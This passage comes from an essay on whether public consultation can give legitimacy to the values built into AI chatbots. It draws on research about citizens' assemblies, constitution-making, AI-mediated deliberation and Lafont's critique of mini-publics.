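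Surveys of real cases have found different results. In Uganda, people who had taken part in making the constitution did not consider it more legitimate than others did. In Tunisia, where a new constitution took effect in 2014, participants were more supportive. *From Public Participation to Constitutional Legitimacy*, by Maboudi and Nadi, surveyed 1,220 people in Tunisia. It counted even following the news as participation, and only about 6% of those surveyed had attended a meeting on the constitution. People who already liked the project may have been more likely to follow it.

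Tunisians may also have had more to approve of. Maboudi found in *Reconstituting Tunisia* that 43% of the public's proposals appeared in the final draft. Some might have been there anyway, because drafters and citizens can have the same idea independently.

Hirschl and Hudson avoided self-selection by inventing a constitution. In one of their two experiments, people in Australia, Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom read five short constitutional articles, such as "Everyone has the right to life", and could comment on them. Some also voted on how to change each article, for example to permit or prohibit abortion. They later saw a revised version. Some voters saw every change go the way they had asked, others saw every change go the opposite way, and the rest saw random changes. Another group did not vote but read an account of the public's feedback and how the drafters were using it.

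In both experiments, taking part had little effect on support for the constitution, but signs of a fair process could raise it significantly. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that consultation can increase support if the process appears fair, whether or not it changes the text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to narrow the gap between participants and outsiders, because outsiders can still learn how the process was run.

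In the experiment with the five articles, one group read about the drafters' use of feedback, but the revisions it then saw were chosen at random. An AI company could likewise publish an appealing account of an exercise that changed nothing, and people who believed the account might think better of the company's rules. Martin argues that political leaders often use consultation to win support for their own plans, and both authoritarian and democratic governments do this. In 1977 the Soviet government organised about 1.5 million meetings to discuss its draft constitution.

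The finding that taking part had no effect is less certain. Typing a comment into a survey about an imaginary country is a weak substitute for several weekends of discussion. Only 1,150 of the roughly 3,400 people who began that experiment gave usable answers in its second part. The scenario also promised a referendum on the finished constitution, which could have made the process seem fairer, and AI companies do not offer their users such a vote.

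### Checking whether the model changed

A citizen can compare a draft constitution with the final text. Someone who wants to know whether public input changed a chatbot has to check both whether the company changed its document and whether training on the new document changed the model's answers. The company can publish both versions of the document, but an ordinary user can't tell from a few conversations whether the model behaves differently, or why.

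Even participants can doubt that a company will act on their decisions. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, asked 114 Americans to discuss how an AI model should interpret a video of a presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then with one another. The participants then voted on how to improve the model's interpretations. The researchers recorded the votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, to make the voting transparent. Some participants still doubted that anyone would put the result into a model, and suggested government guidelines to make companies comply.

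In experiments on mini-publics, researchers tell people whether the government followed or ignored the recommendations. The public would find it much harder to learn this about an AI company, so a company that ignored its participants might not lose support as the government did among Belgian respondents, and a company that followed their advice might get no credit. An independent group could help the public find out by testing the model before and after the change on questions that participants had helped to choose, and publishing the results.

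### People in many countries

A typical study of citizens' assemblies covers a single country, whose residents can ask whether the members are people like them. A chatbot's users might disagree about which population the members should resemble. A 100-person assembly that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China, four from the United States and none from most countries. OpenAI's survey averaged fewer than 40 people per country outside the United States.

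In the second Irish experiment, overrepresenting one side by five percentage points halved the benefit of having an assembly. If people judged nationality as strictly, no international process of a practical size could satisfy them. But they may be less strict. Unionists and nationalists in Northern Ireland each wanted the other group included, so people can value the presence of others with a very different identity. A French user might likewise want Brazilians and Indians included, or might think that a chatbot in France should follow values chosen in France.

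The preference for public involvement seems to extend beyond rich Western democracies. Survey experiments in Ghana and South Korea also found that people see decisions as more legitimate when the public is involved, but those experiments asked about decisions in people's own countries. Trust in the use of AI for decisions also varies widely by region, according to a 2020 survey covering 142 countries cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. A company could therefore run the same process in two countries and find a wide gap between participants' and outsiders' views of its legitimacy in one and almost none in the other.

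### When AI runs the discussion

AI developers have used chatbots to interview participants, software to manage their discussions and models to turn their answers into proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people react to hearing that AI is used in such ways. They surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 and showed each person six tasks in running a public discussion, such as recruiting a balanced group, checking facts or summarising arguments. For each person, they randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to humans.

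People were less interested in joining a discussion, and expected it to be worse, when AI did one of the tasks involved in running it. Interest fell by 0.15 standard deviations and expected quality by 0.22. The quality measure included whether the process was fair and whether people trusted it. These effects are small, but each came from reading about a single task. People particularly disliked AI summarising the discussion, organising the arguments and combining opinions, which are the tasks researchers consider most promising for AI. They did not mind it checking facts.

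The drop in expected quality depended heavily on what people already thought of AI. Going by the published coefficients, it was about 0.5 points among people one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and 0.1 points among those one standard deviation less worried. If worried people turn down invitations to AI-run exercises, the participants will be people who mind AI less, and their ratings will overstate how acceptable the exercise is to everyone else. Quotas for age and education would not correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide does not match the usual social divisions.

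People who have used such a system can be much more positive. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that the researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
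2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner as if the members had voted.
3. The members rank several such winners and write criticisms of the one they like best.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the members rank those.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator, offering a generous bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that AI is better than an experienced facilitator.

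Tessler and colleagues also tested whether participants liked the revised statements only because they had worked on them. In a separate experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote criticisms, but only some of the new statements took them into account. Participants ranked those statements higher, and effort can't explain the difference because everyone had done the same work. People could apparently tell when a text reflected what their group had said, so their approval is better evidence than a general satisfaction score.

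The German survey and the British experiments gave opposite impressions of AI, partly because the Germans were imagining a process while the British participants had been through one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but point out that people must decide whether to take part before they have that experience. The researchers also asked about different things, and a person can prefer a well-written statement to a clumsy one and still think a human should have run the discussion.

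In the Habermas Machine study, 155 outsiders, who had not been in the groups, also rated the statements. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at expressing the majority's view than those of the human mediators. They saw no significant difference between the two in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority. But most outsiders will never read such a statement alongside the opinions behind it, and will know only that an AI wrote it.

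Outsiders may also find the method hard to accept, because the system chooses a statement by predicting how group members would vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, acknowledges that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. It proposes building rules of fairness into the system and monitoring whether the system follows them. Members can check a statement against their own opinions, but outsiders would have to rely on whoever does the monitoring.

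Legitimacy judgments also seem to depend on how much AI decides. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents considered decisions by politicians without AI the most democratic. They rated the process and its results no worse when politicians chose among an AI's suggestions, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. An AI developer would probably meet less resistance if staff or participants visibly made the choices and AI only drafted the options.

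### General unease about AI

The Germans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey agreed more strongly with statements about AI's risks, in areas such as the economy and election campaigns, than with statements about its benefits. Agreement averaged 4.6 for risks and 3.8 for benefits, probably on a seven-point scale. This unease does not necessarily mean that they reject everything AI companies do, including attempts to consult the public.

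But the statements were about the technology, not about how anyone makes rules for it. Someone who thinks a city is building too many roads can still think its public hearings are fair, and may want more hearings. Similarly, a person who is alarmed by AI might welcome a public exercise as a way to restrain the companies, or dismiss it as a distraction. Answers to general questions about AI's risks don't show which reaction a person would have.

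Even a question about trust in a particular company would not show how people judge its public consultations. A person might distrust OpenAI, think that governments should set the rules for AI, and still prefer that OpenAI consult the public for as long as it sets them. A survey would have to ask separately who should make the rules, whether the company's process is fair, and whether that process is better than leaving the decision to staff.

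Such a survey should still cover unease about AI. The German results show that people who worry about AI's risks judge AI-run discussions more harshly, so widespread worry could widen the gap between participants and outsiders in exercises that rely on AI.

### Which findings to rely on

Whether people like the result will probably matter for AI companies too, because it mattered in research on both governments and Facebook. People who dislike a chatbot's answers on abortion or immigration are unlikely to accept them just because a well-run panel helped write the rules. Few people are likely to know about the process, perhaps even fewer than know about citizens' assemblies, because a company's report mainly reaches people who look for it. Outsiders will probably also prefer some serious public involvement to a decision by staff alone, as they did with the aviation agency.

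It is much less safe to assume that outsiders will prefer ordinary people to experts, or that they will object to giving participants binding powers as strongly as they do in politics. Both attitudes seem to depend on what people think of whoever would decide otherwise. At an AI company that would be the staff, who are neither elected politicians nor neutral specialists.

Three of the differences remain largely untested: the company's role as organiser, the international membership and the difficulty of checking the model. Researchers could test all three in one survey experiment by describing the same exercise to random samples in several countries and varying whether a company or a university ran it, whether the participants came from one country or many, and whether an independent group had confirmed that the model changed. Because each person's answers would count towards all three comparisons,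 about 660 people per country would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the German effect on expected quality.

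## Can participants' approval justify an AI system's values to everyone else?

In Moral Graph Elicitation, 89% of the 500 participants thought the resulting graph of values was fair. A developer that trained a chatbot on such a graph would need to explain why those answers should matter to the people who had no part in it. The natural explanation is an argument in five steps:

1. The participants resemble the public.
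2. They had good information, and the organisers treated them fairly.
3. They endorsed the result.
4. So the public would also endorse the result, if everyone had the same information and the same chance to discuss it.
5. So the result is justified to the public.

The argument is meant to solve a problem of scale. In the classic theory of deliberative democracy, a decision is legitimate to the extent that everyone subject to it has joined an honest discussion and agreed on reflection. Parkinson (2003), in *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy*, points out that meeting this standard is extremely implausible in a complex society. Outsiders will always far outnumber participants, so the theory seems to make almost every decision illegitimate for almost everyone.

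Parkinson's *The legitimation of deliberative democracy*, a thesis that examines four experiments in Britain's National Health Service, proposes two ways to connect outsiders to a discussion they missed. Representation gives a few people a legitimate basis for taking part on behalf of the rest, and publicity lets outsiders follow the arguments and answer them. The five-step argument uses only representation.

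### Do the participants resemble the public?

Participants can match the public on every quota and still hold different views. *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?* (Ballangé, 2024) describes the European Citizens' Panels of 2021 and 2022, which discussed the future of the European Union. The members matched the population in nationality, gender, education and occupation, but fewer than 10% of the people invited agreed to come. At least five of the 31 members interviewed by another researcher said the panels were unrepresentative, and one asked for "not only people who are pro-Europe".

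A few of the French members had not come through the lottery. They had signed up to a website where people test products for small rewards, and had answered an advertisement inviting them to share their opinion and travel in Europe. Ballangé says such cases were marginal, but an outsider who had heard only that the members were chosen at random would have been partly misinformed.

Ballangé proposes balancing a panel's attitudes as well as its demographics. An AI developer could ask everyone it approaches how much they trust AI companies, then choose participants whose answers match the public's. This would correct the most obvious bias in past exercises, which attracted people interested in chatbots. But it would still miss people who distrust the company too much to answer the question.

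### Who chose the options?

Fair treatment during a discussion has limited value if the organisers have already removed the option that people would have preferred. Ballangé's example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll from 2007. On pensions, the organisers asked members about admitting more immigrant workers, making it more attractive to work longer, raising the retirement age, and encouraging people to have more children. Making it more attractive to work longer was the most popular option. None of the options involved taxing the wealthiest or expanding the welfare state, so the result can't show that informed Europeans preferred longer working lives to higher taxes on the rich.

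OpenAI's survey has the same weakness. The company chose the requests and wrote most of the answers people ranked. A ranking of four answers can't show that someone wanted a fifth, or thought a company shouldn't be making the choice. Collective Constitutional AI was more open because participants could write their own principles, although the researchers later removed those they considered irrelevant.

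Participants also need enough background to form their own view. One member of the European panels complained that people given no basic information on the rule of law would go along with the majority or repeat ideas they had picked up. Few people know how a company trains a chatbot. If the company supplies all the background, participants may repeat its view of which rules are practical, and the company may then report that the public agrees with it.

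### What did they endorse?

Saying that participants "endorsed the result" can mean that they liked the event, thought the procedure was fair, or agreed with particular rules. Only agreement with the rules supports the claim that the public would accept them. Even then, participants must have agreed with the rules the company adopted, which they can't have done if they never saw the final text.

People can also agree on a rule for incompatible reasons. Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University and the best-known critic of giving power to mini-publics, gives the example of editing human embryos' genes. One person might permit it because they think it is harmless, and another because they think the benefits to many people outweigh serious risks to a few. These reasons lead to different conclusions about other medical questions.

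Participants' reasons for approving matter more for AI than for most policies. In the experiment with cheese preferences, two models learned different values from identical examples because the developers had justified the examples differently. Suppose 90% of participants agree that a chatbot should not give a personal opinion on abortion, half of them because they think it is likely to be wrong and half because they think it could influence too many people. If the developer writes only the first reason into its model specification, the model may become more willing to give opinions as it becomes more accurate, which the participants who gave the second reason never approved.

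### Would an informed public agree?

If the first three steps held, the fourth would be ordinary statistics. When 89% of 500 randomly chosen people approve of something, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so between 86% and 92% of the public would probably approve after the same experience. (The 500 Americans were not a random sample, so their actual figure doesn't support this calculation.)

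Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects that this conclusion about the public as a whole is much less informative for an individual outsider. She separates two senses in which the members of a mini-public are supposed to be "like us". The first, that they are ordinary people without a party or lobby behind them, is plausible. The second, that they share our values and aims, can't be true for everyone, because a panel that mirrors a divided public is itself divided. For example, someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce, and a representative panel will contain people who agree with each.

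She adds that a minority of the members usually reaches the opposite conclusion after hearing the same evidence and discussing it for just as long. In her view, outsiders have no more reason to expect that the majority shares their values than that the minority does.

This goes too far, because an outsider who has no idea which side they would take can reasonably treat a vote of 90% to 10% as evidence that they would probably join the 90%. Lafont accepts something close to this in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to her critics. The political theorist Robert Goodin had described a citizen who defers to majorities because, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their own way most often. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly.

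But most people know something about their own values, and this can change how likely they should think they are to agree with a rule. Suppose 80% of participants support a rule about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. A fifth of the participants are religious conservatives, and 40% of them support the rule, compared with 90% of everyone else. The total is (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 90%) = 80%. For a religious conservative who didn't take part, the 80% figure is misleading, because their own chance of agreeing is about 40%.

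Developers could reduce this problem by publishing results separately for people with different values. The formula in Collective Constitutional AI partly does this, since a principle scores well only if both groups of voters support it. An outsider could vote on the same statements to find out which group they resemble. They would then be relying on their own judgment instead of trusting the participants, as Lafont says of people who check a mini-public's reasoning for themselves.

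### Being informed makes participants less typical

Lafont objects mainly to the last step. She describes a mini-public as both a mirror, because its members resemble the population, and a filter, because discussion replaces hasty opinions with considered ones. The two advantages that supporters want to claim are in conflict, because the more discussion changes members' views, the less those views match the public's. If discussion changes nothing, an ordinary poll would have done just as well. She cites Parkinson's observation that members who have studied a question become more like experts on it than like ordinary citizens.

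A defender can answer that the members are supposed to change their minds, because they represent what the public would think if it were informed. Lafont accepts that a well-run deliberative poll can show what most of an informed public would think. She denies that this gives its members a right to decide, because the actual public must live under the decision and nobody has persuaded them. She calls it "a clear case of usurpation" to speak in the public's name when the public is on record as disagreeing.

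One of her examples is a mother who has forbidden her son to text while driving. The mother is sure he is wrong, but she still owes him an explanation that takes his objections seriously, because without one he can only obey her and can't come to agree. Showing him that a group of well-informed teenagers supported the ban might make him think again, but it wouldn't answer his objections.

Persuading the public also has practical benefits. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested that a body including ordinary citizens should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit anger over a single horrible crime. Lafont replies that European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have settled the question for themselves. A small group's decision leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. Likewise, if participants decide that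 a chatbot should present both sides of a political dispute, and most users never hear why, one widely shared example of a bad answer could turn them against the rule.

Someone could drop the appeal to representation and say that the result is justified because informed people produced better rules. Lafont thinks this defence undermines the case for using a cross-section of the public. If only quality matters, organisers should choose whoever gives the best answers, which might mean specialists, foreigners with relevant experience, or a panel that excludes biased people, as jury selection does. A developer that relied on this defence could no longer say that its participants spoke for the public, and would have to show that they produced better rules than, say, a group of child psychologists and security researchers.

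Elected politicians are usually better informed than voters too, and few people think this disqualifies them. Lafont answers that voters can choose candidates who share their aims and remove those who disappoint them. Nobody outside an AI developer's exercise chose its participants or can dismiss them. But outsiders can't choose or dismiss the company's staff either, so her objection doesn't give staff a better claim to decide alone.

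Writing about governments, Warren (2020) similarly argues in *Participatory Deliberative Democracy in Complex Mass Societies* that most real mini-publics only advise, and that many bring the public into decisions officials used to make alone. A mini-public that advises an AI company doesn't take a decision away from voters, as one that replaces a referendum does, because voters never had that decision.

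### Relying on people who had time to study the question

Nobody can study every rule that affects them, so people constantly rely on others who have studied the rules they haven't. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012 that mini-publics could serve as "trusted information proxies" for people who don't have time to examine an issue.

Warren and Gastil developed the idea by asking what makes such trust reasonable. They treat trust as a judgment that a person can make well or badly. To trust a doctor sensibly, a patient needs reasons to believe that the doctor is competent and has the patient's interests in mind. Medical training and professional rules supply those reasons, so the patient doesn't have to understand medicine. People who can rely on some advisers in this way have more time to watch the ones they don't trust.

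Warren and Gastil think citizens have good support of this kind when they judge professionals, but almost none when they look for reliable information on a disputed political question. Mini-publics could help fill that gap because their members have no election to win, and outsiders can see that they spent days learning about the subject. This is a modest role, since mini-publics would only help people decide for themselves.

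Lafont's reply to her critics distinguishes three things that someone who defers to another person might lack:

- knowledge of the subject
- any reason for choosing this person to defer to
- a reason to expect that this person's decision will fit their own values and aims

She accepts the first, since a voter who knows nothing about pensions can still sensibly follow a party whose aims they share. But having some reason to defer isn't enough. People who freely appoint a dictator, and can dismiss him later, still aren't governing themselves while he rules. Deference is compatible with self-government only when people have reason to expect that they would agree with those they defer to, and she thinks a mini-public's majority can't give them that reason.

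She also worries about many people following a panel's advice without looking into it. If blind support raises a proposal's share of the vote from 65% to 80%, its opponents face what looks like an overwhelming majority, though many of those voters never considered the question. A developer could create the same impression by reporting that most users accept its rules, when most of those users had assumed the participants knew best.

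Pow and colleagues answer Lafont by arguing that outsiders who see the members as people like themselves may feel represented, and so regard the result as partly their own, even though they can't vote the members out. Knowing that they could have been members themselves may strengthen this feeling. As Pow and colleagues expected, the survey in Northern Ireland found a link between perceived similarity and support.

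Lafont accepts that people may feel this way, but says surveys can't show whether they ought to defer. She also argues that the survey supports her, because respondents didn't think it was enough for members to be ordinary people. They cared most about including members who shared their position on the issue.

She is right that a feeling of connection doesn't establish a right to decide. She also notes that unionists and nationalists each wanted the other side included, which she takes as a sign that people understand a representative panel can't consist only of people like them. But people who only wanted members to agree with them would have had no reason to want their opponents there, so both groups may also have been judging whether the discussion would be fair. Trust based on fairness can be reasonable even for someone who expects to lose.

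For outsiders to think "it could have been me", participants must also be chosen by a lottery open to everyone. Most AI exercises have recruited from survey companies' panels, so the great majority of chatbot users could not have been invited.

### What would make the trust reasonable?

Ballangé separates reasons to think trust would be useful from reasons to think someone deserves it. Telling an atheist that belief in God would be comforting gives him no evidence that God exists. Similarly, telling people that trust in mini-publics is good for democracy gives them no evidence that a particular mini-public was well run. Organisers who hid a rigged selection well enough might produce as much trust as those who ran an honest one.

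She argues that trust is reasonable only if the deliberations are open to the public throughout and the members can justify their conclusions to people who weren't there. To meet the second condition, she suggests that members write down their reasons for each important choice and that the organisers publish this record unedited. She would also give the public a say before and after the mini-public meets. A poll or online discussion would supply its starting material, and the public would then respond to its reasoned proposals, ideally over several rounds.

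An AI developer could do most of this. It could publish the briefing material, the options it rejected, the participants' reasons and the dissenting views, then invite comments on a draft before training a model on it. Private conversations during a discussion might need to stay unpublished, since people may speak less freely in front of an audience.

Published material may reach few people. Parkinson's research on the health service found that the media can carry only a narrow range of arguments. Even so, outsiders who never read the record benefit if hostile journalists and rival companies can search it for faults, because finding none would be better evidence than the organiser's assurance.

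### When does outsiders' doubt count against a process?

Neither participants' approval nor outsiders' doubt can establish whether a process is legitimate. Perceived legitimacy isn't sufficient for normative legitimacy, since people can trust a process whose organisers have fixed the result, as they did in the experiment with simulated votes. It isn't necessary either. Suppose a panel with a proper legal mandate does careful work, and a false rumour spreads that its members were paid actors. The panel's perceived legitimacy would collapse, but its right to do the work wouldn't change.

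If nobody accepts a sound process, people may refuse to cooperate with it, and the organisers have failed to convince those they meant to serve. But failing to persuade people is a different problem from having no right to decide, and it requires a different remedy.

Some of the doubt in surveys about mini-publics may also consist of what Goldberg calls "non-attitudes", answers that people make up on the spot. Doubt of that kind says little about any particular process. How much weight other doubts deserve depends on the reason behind them:

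| Reason for doubt | Does it count against the process? |
|---|---|
| The person has never heard of it | Not against its fairness, but the organisers may have done too little to publicise it |
| The person believes something false about it | No, unless the organisers caused the mistake |
| The person dislikes the result | Only if the process ignored or misrepresented the reasons for their view |
| The person distrusts the company | Yes, where the company controls the options or can discard the result unseen |
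| People with a relevant view or experience were missing | Yes |

Dislike of the result is the hardest of these to assess. People often notice a flaw in a procedure only because a bad result made them look. A blind user who finds a chatbot's new rule on describing images useless may then discover that no blind people took part, which is a good objection to the process even though the complaint began with the result. Some critics will object only because they didn't get the result they wanted, but it would be convenient for a developer to dismiss every critic this way.

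One way to sort the doubts would be to give doubters an accurate account of the process, including participants' strongest criticisms, and ask them what they still object to. Any remaining objections deserve an answer, but they aren't a veto, since some people will still object because the process included a group they despise.

According to Lafont, a majority must offer arguments in response to the concerns of the people it overrules, even when it finds those concerns wrongheaded. That seems the right standard for informed doubts about an AI company's rules. The company would have to explain publicly why it kept a rule that many people oppose, which is harder than pointing to a high satisfaction score.

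### Does an AI company need the public's permission?

The five-step argument presupposes a single public whose agreement would settle the matter. Lafont's theory is about the citizens of a country, who share laws, elections, courts and a public debate in which the losers can try again. She notes that considered opinion on disputed questions differs drastically between countries. A chatbot's users in Brazil, India and France have no common institution through which they could authorise its values or withdraw that authority. Even a perfect random sample of them would consist of customers who have never agreed to make decisions together.

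A country could decide for itself what values the AI models offered there should have. Its parliament could convene an assembly to draft principles, debate the draft, and require companies to train their models accordingly. The principles would then have the authority of that country's law, and citizens could campaign to change them. An American company's survey can't have that authority, however many countries it covers. But models would have different values in different places, and authoritarian governments could impose principles too.

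One could also argue that a company doesn't need the public's permission to set its chatbot's values. Newspapers and publishers choose their own editorial standards without asking the public, and readers who object can go elsewhere. Lafont bases the duty to justify a decision on citizens' use of the law to coerce one another. A company that decides how its chatbot discusses religion isn't coercing anyone in that sense, and elected governments can still regulate it. On this view, inviting the public to set the chatbot's values adds cost without meeting any obligation. It might even do harm if a company uses its own forum to argue that the public has already decided and lawmakers don't need to act.

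Warren argues that people should be able to influence any organisation whose decisions affect them, including those in the market. Lafont prefers to give a say to the people who are subject to a decision, and she doesn't think that looking beyond the state requires Warren's broader principle. Her version suits an ordinary chatbot better, because almost every large company affects almost everyone, and it is hard to see how they could all have a say in each one.

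The comparison with a newspaper fails where people can't choose another model. A benefits office might use a model to assess claims, or a school might require pupils to use one. Claimants and pupils are then subject to the model's rules much as they are to the institution's other rules. Because the office or school imposed the model on them, it owes them the justification, and the developer's survey of the general public would be a poor substitute.

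### What can a developer reasonably claim?

Much of the criticism so far applies only to the boldest conclusion a developer might draw. More modest claims need less support:

| What the developer says | What it would need |
|---|---|
| "Participants found problems we had missed" | At least one good point that staff had overlooked |
| "These people preferred these rules" | Honest reporting of the options, the votes and the dissent |
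| "Most of an informed public would probably agree" | A sample that also matches the public's attitudes, balanced information, and similar results when someone else repeats the exercise |
| "You can rely on their advice" | All of this, plus a public record of their reasons and results for people with different values |
| "The public has authorised these values" | A decision by the public itself or by institutions it controls, and a way to reverse it |

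The first claim doesn't depend on representation. The constitution from Collective Constitutional AI put more emphasis on the needs of people with disabilities than Anthropic's did. If that exposed a real gap in Anthropic's constitution, the suggestion would have been just as useful from one person as from a thousand.

The third claim could interest outsiders without requiring them to defer. Lafont suggests several such uses for mini-publics. When members disagree with the wider public, minorities can use the result to reopen a debate that the majority thought was over. When members and the public agree but the authorities do something else, the result puts pressure on the authorities, who can no longer say that people would change their minds if they understood the issue. Mini-publics can also examine questions that most people don't know they should care about, such as new gene-editing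 techniques, and warn the public that it needs to form an opinion.

Each of these has an equivalent in AI. Participants might support a rule that most users currently dislike, and their reasons would be worth publicising. If participants and a poll of the general public both wanted chatbots to forget past conversations by default, a company that kept them could not easily dismiss that preference as uninformed. An exercise on AI agents could identify the few decisions, out of hundreds in a model specification, that most deserve public debate.

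No exercise that a company runs and can overrule can support the last claim. None of the AI value-setting processes described so far gave the public a vote on the result or a way to withdraw its consent. Higher ratings from participants or a larger sample wouldn't change this.

A company can still give its participants more influence without claiming the public's authority. Lafont mentions, without endorsing it, a requirement that the US Supreme Court consider a mini-public's recommendations and explain any decision against them. This resembles Level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where participants' rules take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them. If the company also had to publish its reasons, outsiders who disagreed with a rule would know which argument to answer before the next version.
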